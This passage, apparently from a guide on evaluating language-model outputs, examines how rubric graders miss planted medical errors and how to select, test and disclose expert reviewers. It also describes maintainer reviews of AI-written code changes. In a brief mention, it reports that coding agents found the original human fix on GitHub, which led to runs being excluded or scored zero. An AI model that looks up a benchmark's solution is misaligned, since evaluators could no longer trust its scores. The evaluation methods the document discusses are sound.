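| Threshold error | Gives the right action with the wrong cut-off or target | 100% | 15.8% | 88% |
| Failure to seek information | Does not ask for facts it needs | 55.6% | 0% (six pairs) | 33% |

Across all types, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 31.1% of pairs, the two versions tied in 57.7%, and the version with the error scored higher in 11.2%. Farrow and colleagues summarise this with paired AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the share of wins for the original plus half the share of ties. This equals the chance of picking the original by choosing the version with the higher score and tossing a coin when they tie. A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin every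 time.

| Benchmark | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

This test is lenient, because an error counts as detected if the answer containing it scores even one point below the original. Some detections are also luck. When the researchers had the same judge grade the HealthBench answers again on another day, 13% of the pairs changed category. If noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, about 11 of the 31 percentage points are noise, and the rubrics caught the error in roughly one pair in five. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, scored the original higher about 40% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1.

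The planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own, so these figures do not show how many dangerous answers get good scores in practice. The researchers also did not check the original answers for errors. But neither problem explains why a wrong dose that every reviewer considered important usually left the score unchanged.

### Why wrong doses get through

A physician who reads a question about chest pain knows before seeing any answer that a correct one should mention urgent care, and writes a criterion for it. An answer that under-triages by telling the patient to wait will fail that criterion. To catch a wrong dose, the physician would have to guess which drugs the model will mention and write an acceptable range for each. Thresholds are even harder to anticipate. One of the study's examples changes a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85, and a long answer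 may contain several such numbers. This is why 72% of questions with a planted dosage error and 88% of those with a threshold error had no relevant criterion, compared with 24% for under-triage.

Farrow and colleagues found that longer HealthBench rubrics were only slightly better than short ones at telling right answers from wrong ones. Questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the extra criteria broke ties in favour of the wrong answer about as often as the right one. Paired AUROC was 0.573 for the shortest rubrics and 0.597 for the longest, which had at least 16 criteria.

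Criteria that state a particular fact are more useful. In a separate test, the team graded pairs of correct and false answers to medical research questions, using rubrics that a language model wrote with access to most of the source study's abstract. On the hardest questions, these rubrics reached a paired AUROC of 0.792. Without the criteria that check specific facts, the AUROC fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, people who write rubrics for open advice rarely have a text that contains the answer.

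This explanation fits omissions less well. Most questions with a planted omission had a relevant criterion, yet the score fell in only a third of pairs. The judge seems to be bad at detecting omissions. When the researchers asked it directly whether an answer left out a critical step, instruction or safeguard, its answer was yes for only 2.2% of the answers from which they had removed one.

### What a total score hides

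Points on different criteria can offset one another, so even a criterion that covers the right issue has limited influence on the total score. Adding up points also treats criteria as independent, but clinical decisions often depend on one another. Dhole and colleagues give the example of a patient with a penicillin allergy. The allergy should trigger a separate set of rules that reward alternatives to penicillin and penalise recommending amoxicillin, a related drug, without a warning, but a flat list of criteria has no way to trigger them.

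In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case and warn that an answer can earn scattered points while omitting key safety checks. Their alternative score gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. They chose ten because physicians who wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases met only 10.19 criteria on average, or 34%. This low score suggests that a rubric can list far more than a competent answer needs. The threshold also does not guarantee safety, because all criteria count equally and an answer could meet 29 of them while missing a critical safety check.

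The wording of criteria also affects scores. Some HealthBench Professional criteria give full points for mentioning "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split each of these into separate items that shared the points. If a criterion worth six points lists three options, an answer that mentions one of them gets six points before the split and two after it. In the affected conversations, scores fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and judge. Either version may be appropriate. One suitable drug is enough for the child's painkiller, but the physician may want every warning sign on a list.

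Splitting all the combined criteria did not change the ranking of six models. A rubric can therefore be good enough to compare models even if its percentages mean little by themselves, but it is less suitable for approving an individual answer. Dixit and Hosseini also had five language models look for gaps in the rubrics. In 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the five found at least one missing criterion. The exact figure is uncertain because the models often disagreed about which rubrics had which faults and no clinician checked their findings, but it is consistent with the results from the planted errors.

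### Catching some of the errors that rubrics miss

Even with criteria written for specific errors, a judge can still miss most errors of some types. Farrow and colleagues added one penalty criterion for each of their 13 error types. The judge then identified 86.4% of the over-triage errors and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but only 30.8% of the dosage errors and 16.7% of the threshold errors. A judge instructed to look for wrong doses still needs to know the correct dose.

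The judge appeared to catch 90.6% of fabricated evidence. To check this, the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024. The judge called 29 of them fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that the date was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it was wrong in eight cases out of ten. Testing the criterion only on fabricated studies would have made it seem to work.

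The team also tested fact-checking on 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored as ties. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one and judged whether the results supported it. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did especially well on wrong doses, which rubrics usually miss.

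However, in 55.3% of the original answers, the fact checker also flagged the claim at the spot where an error was later planted. The share with a flag anywhere in the answer is probably higher. Some of the flagged claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the original answers. But if half the answers in a batch had a planted error, only about 58% of the flags at those spots would point to one. This kind of fact checking can show a clinician where to look, but it cannot replace the clinician's verdict. A curated medical source might produce fewer false alarms than a web search.

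### When to send an answer to a clinician

It pays to test the rubric before using it to grade anything. The evaluator can take a few good answers, change a dose in one, delete a warning from another and grade them again. If the scores stay the same, the rubric needs more specific criteria, or a clinician has to check those points by hand. After that, the evaluator can go through these questions for each answer:

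1. Does the question contain every fact needed to answer it, and do clinicians accept only one answer? If so, grade it with a key and stop here. If the answer is in free text, have a clinician read a sample of the verdicts, because an LLM judge may misread the wording.
2. Would the right advice change if the patient were a child, pregnant, allergic to something or taking another drug? Unless the answer asks about this or covers each case, send it to a clinician.
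3. Does the answer contain a dose, a schedule, a cut-off or a cited study that no criterion checks? Look it up in a drug reference, guideline or publication database. If the source disagrees or there is no clear source, send the answer to a clinician or, for drugs, a pharmacist.
4. Could following the advice delay urgent care, or lead someone to start, stop or change a treatment? Send it to a clinician even if it has full marks, and ask specifically what is missing.
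5. Did the answer fail a safety criterion or incur a penalty? Send it to a clinician however high the total is.

The rubric score is enough for the remaining answers if the purpose is to compare models. If patients will act on the advice, a clinician should also read a random sample of the high-scoring answers, because errors that the rubric's writers did not foresee would otherwise go unnoticed there.

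## Choosing and qualifying the reviewers

Writing down the exact question first helps an evaluator find experts who can answer it. A cardiologist may know little about whether a child's rash is urgent, and a programmer with 20 years' experience may never have seen the project whose code needs reviewing.

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the code do what the description asks? | A programmer who knows the language |
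| Would the project accept the change? | A maintainer of that project |
| Could an attacker exploit the code? | A security specialist |
| What could be wrong with this patient, and how urgent is it? | A generalist, such as a family or emergency doctor |
| Is this the right treatment for a known condition? | A specialist in that condition |
| Are the drug, the dose and the combination safe? | A pharmacist or clinical pharmacologist |
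| Can the patient carry out the instructions at home? | A nurse |
| Is the answer clear? | Patients |

### Programmers, maintainers and security specialists

Any programmer who knows JavaScript can check whether the slicing function returns the right text, but judging whether the agent's extra checks are welcome requires knowledge of the project. Outsiders can learn some of a project's habits. The developers who checked SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI were not necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know each one. Reviewers in the SPICE study, covered in the section on costs, did not know the projects. With enough time, an outsider can judge whether a patch solves the problem, but can only guess whether the maintainers would merge it.

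Experienced code reviewers may lack skill in security, because ordinary reviews seldom deal with it. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. In another study it cites, reviewers often flagged problems with timing and memory use but often missed SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command.

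Reviewers often don't look for security flaws unless someone asks them to. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed a code change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic method. Of the reviewers, 71% had at least three years' professional experience. Those told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant improvement, even one tailored to the flaws in the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites a similar result for accessibility, meaning how well disabled people can use a program. Without explicit guidance, developers, especially novices, missed important accessibility problems in AI-generated code.

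It therefore makes sense to ask every reviewer a separate question about security. But both flaws in the experiment were of well-known types, so the result doesn't justify relying on general programmers to find subtle ones.

Years of experience do not reliably indicate skill. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) cites a study of 307 GitHub users in which the security of their code varied with years of experience, and another on password storage in which years of Java experience made no significant difference. Students are cheaper than professionals and can sometimes replace them. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment that used mostly master's students, and cites a finding that students are a valid proxy for professional developers in security studies. But that finding comes from a task in which people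 wrote code to store passwords, and Braz and colleagues point out that writing code and reviewing it are different activities. The researchers who ran the experiment claim only that their students resemble early-career developers.

### Which clinician to ask

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared how doctors with different backgrounds judged the same answers. They used 70 medication questions that clinicians had sent to the drug information centre of a German university hospital, nearly every one about an individual patient. For each question, three doctors assessed the centre's answer and one from ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and noted whether each answer contained a factual error.

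| Evaluator | Years of experience | Errors found in ChatGPT's answers | Errors found in the centre's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident in internal medicine and toxicology | 1 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Resident in internal medicine | 4 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology | 23 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

All three preferred the centre's answer at least 97% of the time, so any one of them could have identified the better source. They agreed much less about which answers contained errors (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49). A junior doctor may be enough to compare two sources of very different quality, but finding individual errors takes more expertise.

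Some of the errors were easy to spot, such as ChatGPT describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. But ChatGPT also recommended using the INR blood test to monitor a newer group of blood thinners, for which the test is unsuitable. A reviewer who seldom prescribes those drugs could easily miss that error.

The pharmacologist flagged the most answers in both sets, but the resident with four years' experience flagged fewer of ChatGPT's answers than the resident with one year. Because there was only one doctor at each level and nobody established which flagged errors were real, the effects of expertise and strictness can't be separated using these numbers.

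The choice between a generalist and a specialist depends on how much the question has narrowed the problem. The patient with sudden blurred vision has no diagnosis yet, and a family or emergency doctor is used to deciding which possible causes are urgent. Once the patient is diagnosed with a detaching retina, an eye surgeon is the better judge of treatment. Specialty may matter less for grading general health conversations, since it had only a weak effect on physicians' verdicts in HealthBench (see the section on disagreement).

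### What patients can judge

Patients act on medical advice but are poor judges of whether it is right. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions and the doctors' replies from an online health service, then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the model's answers, which the researchers sorted into high and low accuracy. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

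In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice as the doctors'. The "low accuracy" label included answers that one physician accepted and the other three rated "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than wrong. Even so, a panel that accepts 87% of the answers physicians doubt is of little use for checking accuracy.

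People are better at rejecting inaccurate medical advice when the error is blunt. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies, five of which the researchers had labelled inaccurate without consulting a clinician. Only 11% of participants accepted a reply claiming that heartburn "is never dangerous". But 36% accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration; 42% rejected it, and the rest were neutral. A larger panel of similar people would not have produced a majority against that reply. Participants who felt confident about understanding health information trusted the replies about as much as everyone else did, so asking reviewers about their confidence is unlikely to identify the better judges.

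Patients' ratings of clarity are still worth collecting, because clinicians' ratings cannot replace them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a Reddit forum. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, and their ratings clearly separated the chatbots. The laypeople rated ease of understanding, usefulness for taking action and trustworthiness, and they rated all three chatbots about equally well. This contrast proves little because the two groups rated different qualities. A more informative result is that laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The sample is small, but it suggests that an evaluation needs both groups, with separate questions for each.

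### Who reviewed the answers in 71 studies

Few evaluations divide the work this way. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health care studies from 2023 to July 2025 in which people judged answers from language models.

| Reviewers | Studies |
|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 51 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 5 |
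| Clinicians together with others, such as patients, students or researchers | 9 |
| No clinicians | 3 |
| Not clearly reported | 3 |

At least 47 of the studies used five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those used only one or two. In a panel that small, one unusually strict reviewer can change the result. Yang and colleagues also warn that clinicians from a single specialty may share the same perspective, while real patient care decisions often involve several professions. In some studies, reviewers rated things outside their expertise, as when clinicians judged how easily patients would understand an answer.

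Three of the studies also did not state the reviewers' specialty or did not say clearly who the reviewers were. Five did not define what the reviewers were rating, which makes it hard to tell whether they were the right people to rate it. Definitions matter because studies used the same word for different things, such as "usefulness" for relevance, completeness or clarity. Some researchers reported that their reviewers applied the same criteria differently because they had not been trained enough.

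### An entry test

A medical licence does not guarantee accurate answers. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians got 22 of 30 test questions right (73%) when one physician answered each question. On 60 other questions, where two physicians answered and the researchers adjudicated disagreements, accuracy was 92%. Language models had written the questions, so a few of the physicians' mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Even so, relying on one untested physician per answer would be a considerable risk.

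Evaluators usually screen reviewers with an entry test made of items with agreed answers. For code, running the program can often settle the answer. For medicine, several specialists can grade each item separately, and the evaluator keeps only the items they agree on. Evaluators can also make test items by planting an error, such as a changed dose, in a good answer. Items that good experts disagree on don't belong in the test, because a candidate could fail for holding a reasonable view. Leaving them out makes the test easier than the real work, so a reviewer's score probably overstates their accuracy on hard cases.

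Candidates should first practise on separate items and learn why each of their answers was right or wrong. OpenAI gave its developers this kind of detailed feedback alongside its entry test for SWE-bench Verified, and Yang and colleagues recommend training and practice rounds for medical reviewers.

A short test lets through many weak reviewers. If a candidate gets each item right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least m of n items right is:

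P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n

Suppose a candidate reviewer must get at least nine of ten test items right to qualify, and has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. The chance of getting exactly nine right is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 26.8%, because the one mistake could fall on any of the ten items. The candidate therefore has about a 38% chance of passing.

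| Candidate's accuracy | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 5% |
| 90% | 74% | 62% |
| 95% | 91% | 96% |

Both tests require 90% correct answers, but the longer one separates strong candidates from weak ones much better. If half the candidates are right 80% of the time and the other half 95%, the weaker group makes up 29% of those who pass the short test and 5% of those who pass the long one. Retakes make the short test even less selective. With three attempts, each on new items, a candidate who is right 80% of the time has a 76% chance of passing the short test at least once and a 14% chance of passing the long one.

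If 45 of the 50 answers in a medical qualifying test are safe, a candidate can pass by calling every answer safe without reading any of them. The evaluator can prevent this by making half the answers harmful and setting separate pass marks for the safe and harmful halves.

### Hidden test items

An entry test measures how well reviewers do when they know someone is checking. Later they may get tired, hurry or gradually loosen their standards. To detect this, the evaluator can include unlabelled test items with agreed answers in the ordinary work, perhaps one in every 20. These have to look like the other items, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

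After 400 outputs, each reviewer will have graded 20 hidden items. If the evaluator pauses anyone who got four or more of them wrong, they will pause a reviewer whose accuracy has fallen to 80% about 59% of the time, and one who is still right 95% of the time less than 2% of the time. Pausing reviewers at three mistakes instead raises those figures to 79% and 8%. Before dropping a paused reviewer, the evaluator should go through the mistakes with them, since the agreed answer may itself be wrong.

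### What to disclose about the reviewers

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* contains a useful description of its professional participants: 14 people from three companies, ten of whom reported the highest level of experience in both Java and security vulnerabilities. Readers can see that the group was small and unusually senior. But the participants rated themselves, and a test result would have been better evidence. A full account of the reviewers would cover:

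- how many there were, and how many graded each output
- their profession, specialty or programming languages, years of practice and country, since medical guidelines differ between countries
- for code, whether they had worked on the project before
- how the evaluator recruited, trained and paid them
- where the agreed answers in the entry test came from, the pass mark, how many candidates failed, and how reviewers did on hidden items
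- which questions each group of reviewers answered
- any connection with the model's developer, the people running the evaluation, or whoever wrote the human answers or code used for comparison.

Conflicts of interest are common because the people who plan an evaluation often have the expertise it needs. The three doctors who graded the drug answers for Krichevsky and colleagues also co-wrote the paper. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the ratings, but argue that only people directly involved in the study had the range of expertise it required. They also cite a Danish study in which ChatGPT 3.5 did at least as well as the physicians on 39 of 49 questions about medication, and note that its evaluators were neither independent nor blinded. The two studies used different questions, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the evaluators.

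Employees of a model's developer have a stake in the result. Less obviously, so does a maintainer who wrote the reference patch, who may mark down a change that solves the problem another way. If an evaluator can't avoid using such reviewers, someone with no stake should regrade a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator should publish both sets of grades.

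## Running an expert review of generated code

When tests can't show whether a code change is fit to use, the evaluator has to ask people who know the project. METR's March 2026 study is a good model for such a review. Four active maintainers judged 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 reference patches. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. The agents used five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and their changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

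### Settle the question and prepare the project

The evaluator must first define "accept". If the form asks only whether the code is good, one reviewer may judge whether it works and another whether it is tidy. METR asked maintainers whether they would merge the change or request revisions. It told them to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This exception favours the agents, so readers need to know about it.

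*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers split the same question into six parts: whether a change solves the problem, breaks nothing else, passes the project's build and style checks, includes working tests, touches only what it needs to, and is readable and consistent with the rest of the code. Some of these criteria can conflict. Under the criteria in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an agent given a report of a bug in one place should also fix the same bug in a similar place elsewhere, but a maintainer who likes small pull requests might reject the extra edit. Unless the evaluator decides such points in advance, each reviewer will decide them differently.

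The next step is to restore the project to its state before the original fix. METR did this in private copies on GitHub, so the maintainers could read each change in context and with their usual tools. It also removed debugging files the agents had left, since nobody had asked the agents to clean up.

The agent must not be able to find the original fix. METR had to exclude several runs from an earlier study because the agent had found the human author's pull request on GitHub. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run on that version of the benchmark scores zero if Cognition flags it because the agent consulted a source containing the solution. Blocking the project's pages beforehand wastes fewer runs.

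The evaluator then runs the tests, before any maintainer reviews a change. METR's main analysis counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this shortcut, maintainers also read 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and a valid change had failed the tests on only one task. But METR did not pick these changes at random, and OpenAI's February 2026 audit had found many faulty tests in the same benchmark. It would be safer to send maintainers a random sample of the failed changes as well.

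If agents do have to write tests, Lu and colleagues suggest quickly checking them by running them on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix worked.

### Hide the author and mix in human changes

Maintainers' decisions can depend on who wrote the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests, in which a contributor's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2021 study in which projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people.

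*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of agents' pull requests when the author had not disclosed the use of an agent, and 76.3% when the author had. Prejudice may explain only part of the difference, because the changes and the projects also differed. But people running a review can easily hide who wrote each change by submitting them all from the same account, with descriptions in the same format and no line crediting a model.

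METR told its maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. This blinding was imperfect because a maintainer may remember a patch the project merged years ago, and generated code often has recognisable patterns. Asking reviewers at the end to guess the author of each change would show how well the blinding worked.

Including human-written changes helps measure how strict the reviewers are. To save the maintainers' time, METR used only a random half of the human-written reference patches for its tasks. Several agents had attempted each task, so METR sent out the changes in waves, with no task appearing twice in the same wave. Maintainers were about as likely to accept a change in a late wave as in an early one, so there was no sign that earlier verdicts on a task had swayed them.

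### Record the verdict, its reason and the time

METR's form had fields for a verdict, the main reason for any rejection, an estimate of progress, a confidence rating, two time entries and a written comment. The table adds a field for other faults and another for repair time.

| Field | What the reviewer enters | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Accept or request changes | Request changes |
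| Main reason | Does not solve the problem, breaks other code, poor quality, or other | Poor quality |
| Other faults | Every other fault, marked as blocking or not | Unclear variable name, not blocking |
| Progress | How close the change is to acceptable, from 0 to 100% | 90% |
| Confidence | 1 to 10 | 8 |
| Review time | Minutes spent reading | 12 |
| Repair time | Minutes needed to make the change acceptable | 5 |
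| Time from scratch | Minutes the reviewer would need to write it | 40 |
| Comment | What is wrong and where | Two lines bypass the new function |

The invented entry is based on a real task that Lu and colleagues describe. In a C++ project, every warning was supposed to go through one new function, which prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output is the same, so the code would pass a test of behaviour. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will be written to it.

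Under the benchmark's criteria, this fault is a blocker, meaning it is serious enough to stop a merge. Another maintainer might merge the change and fix the two lines later. Marking each fault as blocking or not shows readers how serious a fault had to be for reviewers to stop a merge.

Reasons for rejection can also show progress that the acceptance rate misses. In METR's study, the acceptance rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus. But on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one wrote working solutions that maintainers rejected only for poor quality.

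Recording only one main reason leaves out the other faults, though. For the earlier study, METR staff marked every kind of failure in 15 changes and found at least three kinds in each. Fixing only the main fault would still have left a change that the project would reject.

Comparing the times shows whether the agent's work was useful. In the invented entry, reading and repairing the change would take 17 minutes and writing it from scratch would take 40, so the agent saved 23 minutes even though the reviewer rejected its work. Reviewers should time their reading with a clock, because the times for repairing the change and writing it from scratch are guesses.

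### Adjust for the human changes that reviewers reject

METR's maintainers accepted only about 68% of the reference patches, but most of the patches they rejected were nearly good enough to merge. On average, they rated the reference patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher.

Merged code is also not always good. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the change the project originally merged, and its audits often found subtle faults in the merged changes.

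If maintainers reject about a third of the human changes, an agent that wrote equally good code would also lose about a third of its changes. METR therefore divides one acceptance rate by the other:

adjusted acceptance = (share of agent changes accepted) / (share of reference patches accepted)

An agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets 34/68, or 50%. Test scores stay the same, because all the reference patches pass the tests.

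Test scores were on average 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is unclear whether pytest as a project has unusually high standards or only its maintainer does.

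METR also estimated the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which an agent's success rate fell to half. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good changes from agents as often as they reject reference patches, and that they never accept a bad change. If they instead accept one bad change in ten, and x is the share of the agent's changes that are good, then 0.68x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.34, and x is 41% rather than 50%. An evaluator can estimate how often reviewers accept bad changes by mixing in some with known faults.

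The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The agent with 34% accepted could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Halving the width of the interval would take about 190 human patches.

### Limits of the March study

The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project normally runs on every pull request, because those checks would not run on old versions of the code. They knew only that the changes had passed tests. An evaluator using a current version of a project can leave the checks on.

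Each agent had one attempt and no feedback. A human author usually revises a pull request after comments, and the reference patches are the final versions that the projects merged. The study therefore doesn't compare agents and people under equal conditions. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that agents are permanently unable to satisfy maintainers.

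The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025. Across successive models, acceptance rose almost ten points a year more slowly than test scores. But this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best of their time, so it is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

### How much work the rejected changes need

METR's smaller study from August 2025 gives a rough idea of how much agents' changes need to be repaired. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library that needed the slicing function and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human authors' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points).

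Staff reviewed 15 changes and found none fit to merge. They estimated that each would take 42 minutes to repair on average. For the four that had passed the tests, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Problems with documentation and formatting were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed.

METR calls these time estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each change with the human version, without asking the original authors. The March study fixed several weaknesses of the earlier one by using real maintainers, hiding who wrote each change and including human-written changes. It also covered more tasks and models.

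However, the March tasks were much smaller. METR puts their average reference patch at about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the August study. Longer changes leave more room for mistakes, so the two acceptance rates are not comparable.

### Why projects reject agents' changes

GitHub already has millions of decisions on pull requests, and counting them costs much less than paying maintainers. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) studied why projects closed 306 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude without merging them. They found 14 reasons, which they sorted into four groups.

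| Group | Reasons and number of changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Inactivity 53, replaced by another change 18, low priority 3, project redesigned 1, submitted only as a test 1 | 76 |
| Implementation | Incorrect fix 17, wrong approach 8, misunderstood requirements 2, incomplete fix 2, wrong project 2 | 31 |
| Agent or provider | Agent failed or was unreachable 23, usage limit reached 3 | 26 |
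| Builds and tests | Failed automated checks 21, broke existing features 1 | 22 |
| No clear reason | | 151 |

Only 53 of the 306 rejections (17%) are in the two groups about the code itself. Projects automatically closed the same number because nobody had responded to them for a set time. The labels are uncertain because the two researchers who assigned them disagreed on 93 changes, and a third researcher had to settle those.

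*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) studied 353 rejections from the same large dataset, including changes that were not bug fixes. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% had to do with the project's workflow, such as duplicate work, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A low merge rate on GitHub can therefore mean that a project is slow or disorganised.

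Poor style, one of the main complaints of METR's maintainers, is not among the 14 reasons. In everyday work, maintainers may fix such problems themselves. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers asked for revisions or added their own edits in 15.4% of merged changes, often because of missing tests or project conventions.

A high merge rate can be just as misleading. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 pull requests from developers who used the coding agent Claude Code. Developers merged their own pull requests in 95% of cases, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else, so most of these merges were not expert reviews.

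Hua also followed developers who switched to newer models in 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the share of pull requests merged within a week did not rise. That share was already about 94.5% before the switch, so it had little room to improve. The result doesn't show whether an independent maintainer would have preferred the newer models' code.

A commissioned review avoids most of these problems. Reviewers don't close a change because a timer ran out or a colleague fixed the bug first, and they give a reason for every rejection.

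### Results with 2026 models

The closest evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark owned by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria in advance, spending over 40 hours on each task. Tests and an LLM judge, rather than the maintainers, then apply the criteria to each change. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

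In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, from October, has larger tasks and more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and the next best model, Grok 4.7, scored 28.6%.

These figures can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates. An acceptable change can lose points for small faults, so the share of acceptable changes is at least as high as the score. The tasks are also harder. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, nine points more than on version 2.0.

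Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, although its own model, SWE-2, ranked sixth of the eight models it listed. The company keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Still, the results suggest that even strong 2026 models often fail to meet maintainers' requirements when the request leaves some of them unstated.

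### Is a maintainer's approval the right standard?

The projects in these studies are mostly large and long-lived. As METR points out, a project with hundreds of contributors needs strict rules on documentation, formatting and tests, and much other software does not. For example, a researcher who needs a script to rename 2,000 files once will check the new names and then delete the script. A scikit-learn maintainer would reject that script for reasons that don't matter to the researcher.

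The best reviewer is whoever will have to deal with the code later. For a company's payment system, that is an engineer on the team that fixes it when it fails. For a script that renames a researcher's files, it is the researcher, perhaps with help from a programmer who can tell whether the script might overwrite any of them.

If reviewers record why they reject code, the evaluator can report results for more than one standard. Suppose reviewers accept 40 of 100 changes, reject 35 only for poor quality and reject 25 because the code doesn't work or breaks something. The acceptance rate is 40% for a mature library and 75% for software that nobody will maintain. Using the higher figure for a prototype is risky, because companies often keep prototypes in use for years. Security faults should be grounds for rejection under either standard if the code handles private data or input from strangers.

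Maintainers' standards also change over time. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began to use agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents. An acceptance rate from 2026 may reflect more lenient reviewing than the same rate from 2024. Including the same human-written changes in each round of an evaluation would help to reveal such a shift, provided that the reviewers don't remember them.

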